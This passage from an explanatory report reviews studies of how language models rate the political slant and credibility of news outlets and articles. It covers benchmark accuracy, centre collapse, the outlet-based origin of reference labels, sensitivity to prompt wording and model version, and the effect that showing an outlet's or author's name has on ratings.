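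For German outlets, the slant correlations were even higher, between 0.93 and 0.97 with Media Bias/Fact Check and at least 0.89 with each of the survey's seven political camps. On credibility, the models again matched the experts (0.86 to 0.93) far better than most of the public. The survey's camps differ from American parties, so the results for the two countries are only loosely comparable. Media Bias/Fact Check also built its left-right scale around American politics, which may not suit a country with several major parties.

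These credibility figures are much higher than the 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found. One probable reason is that the American outlets had to be prominent enough to appear in surveys by both YouGov and AllSides, whereas Yang and Menczer's thousands of sites include many that few readers would recognise. Another is that one study used Media Bias/Fact Check alone as its benchmark, while the other combined six sources.

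### Recall or judgement

The high scores on famous outlets could reflect either good judgement or memorised ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched their models' explanations for mentions of AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check. They found them in 1.8 per cent of GPT-oss's explanations, 0.04 per cent of Llama's and none of Mixtral's. They take this as a sign that the training data for two of the three models included the ratings. Memorisation could be more common than these percentages suggest, because a model can reproduce a rating without naming its source.

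Loru and colleagues tested this more directly by rerunning their reliability task with only the web address and no homepage text. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Seeing the homepage text made little difference, so most of the rating must have come from what the models already associated with the name. In the published version of this work, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues compared six models with experts and with other human evaluators. They argue that models often match expert ratings by relying on word associations and statistical habits instead of applying criteria to evidence.

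A model's recall may be good enough for a well-known outlet whose character is stable. A reader who asks about Fox News needs the common view of it, which a model can provide. Recall fails for small sites that nobody has described, where a rating would be most useful, and for outlets that have changed. A model trained before AllSides moved The Bulwark from Lean Right to Left could still repeat the old rating.

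The age of the models limits how far these results apply today. Wenzel Neves and colleagues published the most recent of these audits in March 2026, and the newest model they tested was GPT-oss-120b, from August 2025. Later models may recognise more outlets, though in Yang and Menczer's tests larger models abstained more often and made fewer errors. Many chatbots now also search the web before they answer, which a name-only audit does not test.

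## Benchmarks that ask a model to judge the text of a story

An outlet's rating is a poor guide to the slant of a single story, because a slanted paper also prints plain accounts of storms and court rulings. Researchers test how well models rate stories from the text alone by counting how often a model's label matches the story's existing label. The results range from no better than guessing to as good as a trained human coder, and much of that variation comes from how the stories were labeled.

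### Nine models and 12,000 articles

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, gave nine language models the headline and text of 12,000 articles from AllSides, with equal numbers labelled left, centre and right. They asked every model to choose one of the three labels for each article, using the same prompt with a few worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
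|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.0% | 0.462 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 0.448 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.0% | 0.433 | 0.21 |
| Grok 4 | 42.9% | 0.398 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 0.397 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 39.6% | 0.380 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.3% | 0.289 | 0.06 |
| Phi 4 mini | 35.4% | 0.299 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 33.5% | 0.299 | 0.00 |

Because the sample has equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, a model that guessed would be right one-third of the time, however often it used each label. Kappa is accuracy minus this chance rate, divided by one minus the chance rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, that gives (0.480 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.22, or 22 per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Ministral 3 did no better than guessing.

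All five larger models (Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) called too many articles centrist (centre collapse). Three of the four small models did so to a lesser extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 rated articles left or right more often than the other large models and scored highest. DeepSeek V3.2 was more accurate than Phi 4 mini but had the lowest macro-F1 of all the models, which suggests that it put a very large share of the articles in one category.

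The table below uses invented numbers to show how centre collapse can produce a score like Claude's. It covers 300 articles, 100 with each reference label. The accuracy is 48 per cent and the macro-F1 is 0.46.

| Reference label | Rated left | Rated centre | Rated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 35 | 58 | 7 |
| Centre | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Right | 8 | 66 | 26 |

This imaginary model rates 207 articles centrist when only 100 are. Its centre rating is of little use to a reader, because only 40 per cent of the articles it rates centrist are centrist, compared with 33 per cent of articles picked at random. Its left and right ratings are more useful, since about two-thirds of them are correct. It mistakes left for right, or right for left, in only 15 of the 300 articles. So a model with a poor overall score can still be useful when it rates a story as slanted.

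Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was the only one whose ratings did not drift towards the centre. Kennedy and colleagues write that it has a left-wing bias, but also that its ratings tend to fall to the right of the reference labels. Both could be true if they mean that the model rates stories as a left-wing reader would, seeing centrist ones as conservative. One of the claims could also be a mistake, so the direction of the skew is uncertain.

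Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training causes centre collapse by teaching models to prefer cautious language. They did not test this, and their results give a reason to doubt it. Of the nine models, Grok 4 most readily wrote slanted text on request, which they attribute to looser guardrails. But it rated stories left or right less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did.

Another possibility is that many of the articles show little slant. In a second experiment, each model summarised 1,000 articles four times, with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled the summaries. It labelled 95 per cent of Grok's left-leaning summaries left and 83 per cent of its right-leaning ones right, so it could usually recognise deliberate slant. But its labels matched those of the original articles for only 41 to 44 per cent of the larger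 models' faithful summaries, about as poor a result as its 47 per cent on original articles in the first experiment. The evidence is indirect, because one language model was judging text by others, and Grok and Gemini may treat the same features as left-wing.

### Where the reference labels come from

The articles and their labels come from a dataset that Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) built for *We Can Detect Your Bias*. AllSides presents stories from the left, the centre and the right on each major news event. The researchers downloaded 34,737 of these stories, from 73 outlets, along with the label AllSides gave each one. Earlier datasets had mostly applied an outlet's rating to everything it published. Baly and colleagues chose AllSides to avoid this, because they understood it to label articles individually.

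It is doubtful how far AllSides judged each article separately. Only 1,080 articles in the dataset, or 3.11 per cent, have a different label from their outlet, and separate judgements would probably have produced more. The procedures that Baly and colleagues list as the source of the labels, such as blind surveys and editorial reviews, are the ones AllSides uses to rate whole outlets. Their test set is also consistent with labelling by outlet. It has 100 articles from each of 12 outlets, and the most common label covers exactly 500 of the 1,200 articles, as it would if every article from five of the outlets had that label.

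Other researchers who collected stories from AllSides disagree about how the articles get their labels. *Qbias* (2023) reports that four expert annotators labeled every one of its 21,747 articles. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) describes in-house experts who rate both outlets and individual articles over several rounds of review. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) state that each article in a newer set of 17,166 stories inherits its publisher's rating.

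Most of the labels in the Baly dataset probably also reflect the outlet rather than the article. The 97 per cent match could have arisen because AllSides, which picks stories to represent a side, chose ones that are typical of their outlet. Even so, a researcher could reproduce nearly all of the labels without reading the articles.

The centre label is a further problem because its definition varies. Baly and colleagues intend it for articles with a centrist ideology, not for articles that lack political bias. Wang and colleagues' prompts define centre as showing no significant bias or balancing both sides, which is how most readers would understand it. A model that follows such a prompt is therefore applying a slightly different definition from the one behind the label.

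### What a classifier learned from these labels

Baly and colleagues suspected that a classifier could do well on their dataset by recognising outlets instead of slant. They removed the names of authors and outlets from the articles and trained two versions of BERT, a small language model, to predict the labels. They tested both on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. One version's training data included other articles from those outlets, and the other's included none.

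BERT labelled 79.8 per cent of the test articles correctly when its training data included articles from the same outlets, and 36.8 per cent when it didn't. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 41.7 per cent. A benchmark that doesn't keep the training and test outlets separate would report the first figure, which mostly reflects BERT's ability to recognise publications. In a side experiment, Baly and colleagues had BERT identify the outlet from the cleaned text, and it picked the right one out of 73 80 per cent of the time.

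The researchers then tried to make BERT ignore the outlet. Their best method trained it on groups of three articles to treat articles with the same label from different outlets as similar, and articles with different labels from the same outlet as different. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar outlets to 51.4 per cent. A classifier that saw only the Twitter profiles of each outlet's followers, and no article text, scored 62.7 per cent. Combining the profiles with the article text gave 72 per cent. The profiles predicted an article's label better than its text did, which makes sense if the label describes the outlet.

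Claude Sonnet 4.5's 48 per cent is well below BERT's 80 per cent, but within the 37 to 51 per cent range that BERT reached on outlets it couldn't recognise. The comparison is rough, since the two studies tested different samples.

### Neutral stories from slanted outlets

A left-leaning newspaper may print a neutral report of an interest-rate decision. A rater who sees only the text would correctly call it centrist, but a benchmark that takes its reference label from the newspaper's slant counts that answer as a mistake. Even a rater with perfect judgement loses a point on every such story, and all of its supposed errors look like centre collapse.

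This could lower even a perfect reader's score on Kennedy and colleagues' test. If every story from a centrist outlet reads as centrist, and so do half of the stories from left and right outlets, a perfect reader would match all of the centre labels and half of the others, for an accuracy of 67 per cent and a kappa of 0.5. For a perfect reader to score only 48 per cent, 78 per cent of the stories from left and right outlets would have to read as centrist.

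Some of them surely are. *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* (2020), which used 300 articles with bias marked sentence by sentence, describes the clues to bias in news text as subtle and rare. But 78 per cent is hard to believe, because people can match outlet labels much more often than the models did. Wang and colleagues had two trained researchers label 60 recent AllSides stories as left, centre or right. The researchers agreed with each other on 91.7 per cent of the stories (a kappa of 0.87). One matched the publisher's rating on 90 per cent and the other on 81.7 per cent.

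Both researchers used the centre label more often than the publishers' ratings did, and most of their disagreements with those ratings were by one step. So careful human readers also show part of what looks like centre collapse in a model. On these figures, a good reader loses between 10 and 18 points of accuracy when scored against publisher labels, while Claude lost 52. The human scores may somewhat overstate people's accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose the 60 stories by hand, with a balance of left, centre and right labels from GPT. If GPT tends to call stories centrist, a balanced selection would contain more visibly slanted stories than usual.

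### Television segments rated by trained coders

An older model did far better in a study whose human raters judged the text itself. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured slant in 408,464 news episodes from Fox News, MSNBC, CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC, broadcast from January 2013 to March 2025. The researchers split the transcripts into about 3.5 million segments of roughly 800 words, or five minutes of airtime. One of them, Duncan Watts, also worked on the Media Bias Detector, a tool that rates news coverage with language models.

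GPT-4o scored segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), with 50 as neutral, and explained each score in under 30 words. Scoring every segment this way would have cost too much, so GPT-4o scored 86,131 segments, and the researchers trained a small neural network on about half of them to imitate its scores. The network then scored the rest of the archive.

To check the scores, three trained research assistants each rated 250 segments on an 11-point scale. The average of their ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-4o's scores. Dutta and colleagues also computed a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. On this sample, GPT-4o agreed with a human coder about as well as two human coders agreed with each other, with average kappas of 0.87 and 0.88, a difference well within chance.

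R² is the share of the variation in the human ratings that the model's scores account for. It is a stricter test than correlation because it also falls when a model rates every story too far to one side. With a correlation of 0.92, R² can be at most about 0.85, and Dutta and colleagues report 0.83. GPT-4o's scores were therefore close to the coders' in value as well as in order.

GPT-4o's agreement with the human ratings doesn't seem to come from memorised transcripts. The correlation was 0.92 for segments that aired before its training data ended in October 2023 and 0.94 for later ones. A standard older method, which looks for phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, had a correlation of 0.23 with the same ratings.

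Dutta and colleagues repeated the work with four other models on a sample of 10,000 episodes. Compared with the human ratings, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached an R² of 0.82 to 0.84, about the same as GPT-4o, while Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1 reached about 0.75. Grok's scores were more extreme than GPT-4o's, Gemini's and DeepSeek's were closer to the middle, and Llama's were slightly further left. The study's main findings held with every model, including the finding that Fox News was further from neutral on the right than MSNBC was on the left.

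### How far the television result can be trusted

Dutta and colleagues chose the 250 segments so that GPT-4o's scores were spread evenly over the scale, except at the strongly liberal end, where they found very few segments. The sample therefore has more clear cases than typical television, and its wide spread makes agreement look better. If a model's errors are typically about 10 points, R² is 0.84 when the human ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, but only 0.31 when the standard deviation is 12. Most ABC, CBS and NBC programming is close to 50, so agreement within those stations' programmes is probably much lower than the headline figure.

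A second comparison, with an earlier study of television bias, avoids this problem. People in that study had labelled segments as liberal, neutral or conservative. Dutta and colleagues converted GPT-4o's scores into the same three categories, with cut-offs at 40 and 60, and got a macro-F1 of 0.78. This was lower than the agreement with their own coders but far above the 0.46 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored on the AllSides articles.

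GPT-4o also missed left-leaning rhetoric more often than right-leaning rhetoric. The researchers asked it which of eight rhetorical features each segment contained and compared its answers with the coders' majority view. It identified 79 per cent of the segments that supported Republican views and 62 per cent of those that supported Democratic views. It also identified 75 per cent of the segments that were negative about Democratic views and 61 per cent of those that were negative about Republican views. With 250 segments, some of this difference may be chance. If the pattern is real, it would make liberal programmes look milder than they are, and so exaggerate the contrast between Fox News and MSNBC.

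The panel of three coders is also small, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that these research assistants might share the liberal tilt other studies have found in GPT models. The replication with Grok, which they chose partly for its conservative reputation, offers some protection against that, but it can't show where an average American would put the neutral point.

### Headlines and posts about a war

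People don't always agree well when they label the text itself. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used about 15,000 news headlines and Facebook posts on the Israel-Hamas war, written in English or machine-translated into it. Three researchers sorted the items into seven categories, including biased against Israel, biased against Palestine, unbiased and unclear, rather than placing them on a left-right scale. Their agreement was 0.65 to 0.68 on kappa.

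With no definitions or examples in its prompt, GPT-5 matched the human label for 55.3 per cent of 2,961 items, a kappa of 0.34. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 32 per cent, rather than the 14 per cent expected if the seven categories were equally common, because "unbiased" and "biased against Palestine" were far more common than the rest. GPT-5 tended to choose "unbiased" when a text was subtle or belonged to a rare category, which resembles centre collapse on a different scale.

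Banik and colleagues also tried GPT-5 on a subset of 877 items that people had mostly labelled "unbiased" or "unclear". Its accuracy rose to 68 per cent, but guessing with the same mix of labels would have been right about 65 per cent of the time. GPT-5's kappa was 0.09 and its macro-F1 was 0.12.

A version of RoBERTa trained on the researchers' own labels did much better, with 77 per cent accuracy on items not used in its training. Training can fit a model to the way a particular group of annotators applies labels, which GPT-5 had to infer. But Banik and colleagues found that RoBERTa often treated emotive words as bias whatever the context, and treated quotations as the writer's own opinion. For example, it labelled a headline biased when the headline merely reported Benjamin Netanyahu's promise to resume fighting.

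### Why the results are so far apart

| | Kennedy and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Banik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | News articles | Five-minute television segments | Headlines and Facebook posts |
| Source of the reference labels | AllSides, nearly always the same as the outlet's rating | Three coders who rated each segment | Three researchers who labelled the items |
| Answer | Left, centre or right | Score from 0 to 100 | One of seven categories |
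| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Kappa, model and reference | 0.22 | 0.87 (weighted) | 0.34 |
| Kappa, human and human | None reported | 0.88 (weighted) | 0.65 to 0.68 |

Model quality can't explain the gap, since GPT-4o is the oldest of the three models and did best. The choice of statistic explains little of it. In the invented matrix above, giving half credit for one-step misses would raise kappa only from 0.22 to 0.26. The coarse three-way scale doesn't explain the gap either, because GPT-4o still did well when Dutta and colleagues converted its scores into three categories.

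The remaining possible explanations are the labels and the texts. Kennedy and colleagues' models had to predict labels that mostly describe the outlet, while GPT-4o and its human coders judged the same words. This probably explains a good part of the difference, but Wang and colleagues' two researchers recovered outlet labels from short texts more often than the models did. The texts matter too, because cable news hosts openly praise one party and attack the other for minutes at a time, whereas a newspaper report may show its slant only by leaving out one fact. Banik and colleagues' headlines are short and translated, and their categories include "unclear" and "not applicable", so a model can choose the wrong category without misjudging which side a text favours.

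The models in Kennedy and colleagues' benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, ran three later, low-cost models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 8,296 articles from the Baly dataset, but they do not report how often the models matched the labels. They wanted to estimate the average slant of the whole collection, and used the AI ratings to decide which articles a person should check. On a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), their method needed an average of 1,032 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range 0.06 wide, compared with 1,342 for the best competing method.

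The approach corrects for errors in the AI ratings and stays valid even when the models are biased, but it assumes that the human labels contain no errors. If those labels describe outlets, the correction will move the estimate towards the outlets' reputations, even where the models rated the articles correctly.

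## Tests of whether a rating stays the same when the text does

Benchmarks depend on human labels, but researchers can run a simpler check without them by giving a model the same text again and seeing whether the rating changes. They can repeat the request exactly, reword it, send it to another model or a newer version, or change a detail that should not matter, such as the name of the outlet. Each change exposes a different source of error, so a model that rates consistently under one may not under another.

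A consistent rating can be wrong. A model that called every story centrist would give the same label on every run, whatever the prompt or the named outlet, but its ratings would be useless. Consistency is necessary, though, because if a model rates the same story left today and right tomorrow, at least one of those ratings is wrong.

### Repeating the request

Language models generate words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the output is. At zero, a model almost always produces the most likely word, so researchers who want repeatable ratings usually set it to zero. Chatbot users generally can't change the setting.

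One measurement suggests that a model's labels change little when it rates the same texts again. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts for empathy twice, and the two rounds agreed at 0.99 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Llama's agreement with a GPT model was lower, at 0.80, and the models agreed even less with crowd workers. Ratings of slant may be less stable than ratings of empathy.

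A small change in a score between runs can change the label if the score is near a boundary. On AllSides' scale, a move from -0.95 to -1.05 changes the label from Center to Lean Left, while a move from -2.0 to -2.1 leaves the label the same.

### Rewording the request

Rewording the prompt has a larger effect. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 differently worded prompts for the same task and ran them at temperature zero. The task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer needed, such as a person, a number or a place. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6 to 80.8 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2 to 75.6 per cent. GPT-4o mini did best with the instruction to "examine the meaning of the question", and worst with a prompt that began "If someone asks the following question".

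The models appeared much more consistent when Liu asked them to grade the truth of political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-step scale. Liu concludes that tasks that rely on knowledge are less sensitive to prompt wording than tasks that rely on interpretation. But part of the difference comes from the measure. For the question-sorting task, two prompts agreed only if they produced the same label, whereas the measure for graded scales gives partial credit for labels that are close. With six categories, two sets of random labels would agree 17 per cent of the time on the strict measure and score 61 per cent on the lenient one. Slant is also rated on a graded scale, so when a study reports high agreement between prompts, some of that agreement may come from partial credit.

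*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested how results changed when a prompt about investors was reworded in ways meant to keep the question the same. Replacing words with synonyms moved the results by about 3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points. Rearranging the clauses gave results 8 to 28 points away from those of the other versions.

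Liu proposes running several wordings of the prompt and taking the most common answer. Using ten prompts instead of one raised accuracy by about 9 per cent and cut the spread in agreement by 90 per cent, but cost ten times as much. Voting removes errors caused by a particular wording, but not errors that occur under every wording, such as centre collapse.

Both of Liu's models are small and old by current standards, and neither of the two studies measured slant. Newer models may be less sensitive to rewording, but a rating service that uses only one prompt cannot know this without testing others.

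### How much human coders vary

People also disagree about the same text, so a model's inconsistency should be compared with theirs. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes-or-no coding tasks, such as deciding whether a text discusses taxes or attacks an opponent, from 14 published political science studies. For each task, 13 models and the three researchers coded the same 100 texts using the same written instructions (a codebook).

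In the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed with each other most, their average alpha was 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks, agreement among the researchers was 0.28, and the same 12 models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The researchers agreed no more than chance would predict on whether language was emotive.

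The models also disagreed on the same texts that divided people. In the seven easier tasks, the 13 models were close to unanimous when the three researchers agreed, but when the researchers split, the models typically disagreed about as much as in an 11-to-2 vote. For most models, small changes to the prompt also altered the answers more often on the texts that divided people. So some apparent instability in a model is a sign that the text is hard to classify.

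The human standard in this study was low. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the three coders had no training or practice on the tasks and did not discuss hard cases. The slant raters for Wang and colleagues and for Dutta and colleagues agreed with each other far more closely. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped to draft the codebooks, which could have favoured models. The main results held when the researchers repeated the work with the original codebooks from three studies.

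Better instructions helped more than anything else. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one difficult task to add clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the weakest models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow. So asking whether an article's political slant is "left, centre or right" without defining those terms makes disagreement more likely among both people and models.

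### Changing the model or its version

An early test shows how much models' ratings can differ. *Large Language Models' Detection of Political Orientation in Newspapers* (Buscemi and Proverbio, 2024) used 1,000 articles from 40 newspapers in 27 countries, collected over five days in May 2024. ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Gemini Pro and Gemini Pro 1.5 each scored every article, without its author's name, from -10 to 10 on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. The prompt required an answer even if the model was unsure.

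No two models gave similar results. Gemini Pro gave 35 per cent of the articles the most extreme left-libertarian score, -10 on both scales. Gemini Pro 1.5 put most newspapers on the right and authoritarian side. ChatGPT-4 scored the vast majority of articles zero on both scales. A tracker of newspapers' political slant that upgraded from Gemini Pro to Gemini Pro 1.5 would have recorded a large shift to the right in the world's press, although the articles were the same.

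ChatGPT-4's scores also varied least between articles from the same newspaper, which Buscemi and Proverbio describe as less volatile. Much of that steadiness comes from how often it gave a score of zero. Some of those zeros may be correct, because the researchers' program collected articles from homepages without checking that they were about politics. The study has no human ratings of the articles, so it can't show which model was most accurate. The four models are now long out of date, and the result is useful mainly as a record of how much scores can change when a model is upgraded.

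A more recent comparison, *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that the choice of model could reverse a study's conclusion. The researchers collected about 22,000 BBC and Guardian articles from 2020 to 2024 on Russia and Ukraine or on Israel and the Palestinians, to see whether coverage shifted when the wars began. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of BERT already trained to classify political bias each labelled every article left, centre or right.

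The table covers the articles on Israel and the Palestinians. Each figure is the percentage of articles that the model labelled right minus the percentage it labelled left, so a negative number means the model labelled more articles left than right.

| Outlet and model | Before the war | During the war | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, BERT | +20.9 | +34.6 | Right |
| BBC, DeepSeek-V3 | -16.7 | -32.5 | Left |
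| BBC, Gemini 1.5 Flash | -2.4 | -7.0 | Left |
| Guardian, BERT | -16.4 | +12.2 | Right |
| Guardian, DeepSeek-V3 | -43.6 | -57.2 | Left |
| Guardian, Gemini 1.5 Flash | -19.1 | -28.0 | Left |

Chandra and colleagues summarise their results as a shift to the left after the wars broke out, but BERT's labels shifted to the right for both outlets. The abstract also describes BERT as staying near the centre, although BERT labelled 46 per cent of the BBC's wartime articles on Israel as right and 12 per cent as left. The paper has no human labels, so it can't establish which model was correct.

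The models may have used different definitions of "left" and "right". Chandra and colleagues deliberately left the terms undefined in the prompts for DeepSeek and Gemini, and it isn't obvious which side of a left-right scale a report on civilian deaths in Gaza favours. BERT also rated articles differently, by taking a majority vote across overlapping pieces of each one, while DeepSeek and Gemini rated the whole article.

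All three models placed The Guardian to the left of the BBC in coverage of both wars. A comparison between outlets can therefore hold across models even when the absolute scores and the trend over time differ. The 0.79 average correlation among models in Yang and Menczer's audit could hide such differences. Someone who wants to know whether a newspaper's slant has changed needs to use one fixed model version and the same prompt throughout, and should repeat the analysis with a second model.

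### Hiding, showing and swapping the outlet's name

A model may respond to an outlet's name even when it has the full text of the article. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested this with 12 models, most of them small, from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The best known were GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano. The researchers collected 3,855 news events from AllSides, each with one article from a left outlet, one from a centre outlet and one from a right outlet. They asked each model to act as a news editor and choose which article to publish, based on journalistic standards.

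The researchers ran this task with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped, and varied the order of the three articles. In the swapped version, an article from a right-leaning outlet might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name. The models chose fewer right-leaning articles even when the names were hidden, and showing the names widened the gap. Most models, especially the larger ones, chose differently once they could see the names, and favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the names were swapped, they still tended to choose articles with a left-leaning or centrist name, including those from right-leaning outlets.

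Khan and colleagues chart the size of this shift without giving a single figure for it, but a controlled experiment in the same paper gives a sense of scale. The researchers generated pairs of short news stories with equivalent content, attached different outlets' names to them and asked the models to choose between them. If names made no difference, every outlet would win half of its comparisons. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the outlets' win rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so it was common for an outlet to win about a third or two-thirds of the time. Across the 12 models, the standard deviation ranged from 4 points for a DeepSeek model built on Llama to 21 points for Qwen2.5 7B.

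When the researchers left out the stories and asked only which of two outlets had better standards, GPT-4.1 Mini's figure rose to 29 points, about what it would be if the model followed a strict ranking and always chose the higher-ranked outlet. Including the text of two equivalent stories therefore weakened the effect of the outlet's name but did not remove it.

The effect depends on whether the model recognises the name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when shown its full name, but in only 53 per cent when shown its X handle. An obscure local paper may therefore gain or lose little from its name, while a famous outlet's reputation affects how the model judges it.

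Another version of the AllSides task told the models to set aside preconceived notions about news sources and focus on the article's quality. This had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. The same models could follow other instructions. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose among Amazon sellers, telling it to prioritise price raised how often it picked the cheapest seller from 48 to 70 per cent. Prices appear in the input and are easy to compare, whereas a model has no similar way to measure how much an outlet's reputation has affected its choice. Removing the outlet's name is more reliable than asking the model to ignore it, but a model may still recognise a publication from its style, as BERT did in Baly and colleagues' tests.

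Khan and colleagues asked about journalistic standards, which are closer to credibility than to slant, and did not ask for a left-right rating. Expert credibility ratings also tend to be higher for left-leaning outlets, so the preference may reflect the outlets' reputations in the training data rather than their politics. The results make it likely that an outlet's name would also affect a left-right rating, but the size and direction of that effect could be quite different. For example, a model might rate the same paragraph further right under Fox News's name than under CNN's.

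### Changing the author's nationality

A larger experiment changed only who had supposedly written a statement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, and others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, or to an AI model.

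With no author given, average agreement was above 90 per cent for nearly every pairing of writer and rater. Germani and Spitale read this as evidence that the models share similar views. Agreement would also be high if the models wrote cautious statements that few readers would reject. When the author was given as "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. DeepSeek's fell the most, by about 6 points overall and 24 on international relations. The drop there was 14 points for Grok 2, 3 for o3-mini and 5 for Mistral, which was not statistically significant.

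Individual examples were more extreme. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty fell from 85 per cent to zero when the author was described as "a person from China" instead of "a person". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95 per cent to zero when the author was described as American, on the grounds that the proposal did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models expect people to share their government's position and penalise statements that depart from it. The examples support that reading, but a model's explanation of its score is not a reliable record of how it reached the score.

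Some source cues have only a small effect. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study of models judging proposed answers, reports that models rated answers attributed to themselves only 0.10 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale than the same answers attributed to another assistant. The models corrected every wrong answer under both attributions.

### When an outlet's name is evidence

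Some sensitivity to sources may be reasonable, depending on whether the rater can check the claim, Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*. A reader can verify a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it. But most claims people meet are testimony, which they can't fully check, so it matters who is speaking and what they stand to lose. An argument for a carbon tax deserves more weight from a conservative think tank than from an environmental group, provided that the think tank really holds the view and loses something by saying so. A rule to ignore all sources would discard that information.

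Loi objects that current models use sources without a consistent principle. In small trials, Claude Sonnet 4 counted an author's unexpected position against one argument and in favour of another. It lowered its rating of an argument for Germany's constitutional limit on debt when the argument was attributed to a Social Democrat, because the position did not fit the party. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for loosening the limit when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for supporting the limit, because his change of mind made the case more convincing.

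Loi preregistered a larger test of six systems, which produced 2,976 ratings. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were 0.74 and 0.72, respectively. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered both of its ratings, so the effect must depend on how the source fits the argument. GPT-4o's ratings showed almost no such pattern. The test didn't include the arguments without a source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered GPT-6 Sol's national-security rating or College Republicans' name raised it.

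Loi's distinction separates two tasks in rating slant. A rater given only an outlet's name has no other evidence, so it can legitimately use what people have written about the outlet, though that is sometimes out of date. A rater given an article can check the wording and the choice of facts directly. Even the facts a story omits are better judged against other coverage of the event than against the publication's reputation. If a system averages its article ratings into an outlet rating, showing it the outlet's name makes the process circular, because the outlet's reputation then influences the score meant to test that reputation.

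The argument about speaking against one's own interests is also about credibility. A conservative magazine's attack on a Republican president may be more believable because of who published it, but the text favours the same side whoever prints it. The publisher's name helps in judging slant when the text is too short or ambiguous to interpret. A headline saying that a border bill "does not go far enough" could come from someone who wants more deportations or more protection for migrants, and satire can look sincere when the publisher isn't named. The full article would usually settle such cases better than the name.

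Showing the outlet's name could still reduce mistakes overall, because a model that reads text imperfectly can combine its reading with what it knows about the outlet. Suppose a right-leaning outlet publishes 90 slanted stories and 10 neutral ones. A rater that relies only on the name gets 90 of the 100 right but recognises none of the neutral stories. One that reads each story without seeing the name, with 85 per cent accuracy, gets only 85 right but should recognise eight or nine of the neutral ones. The rater that relies on the name also does better on any benchmark that labels articles by outlet, yet it gives readers no more information than the outlet's rating already did.

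## Slant ratings in public use and what their users say

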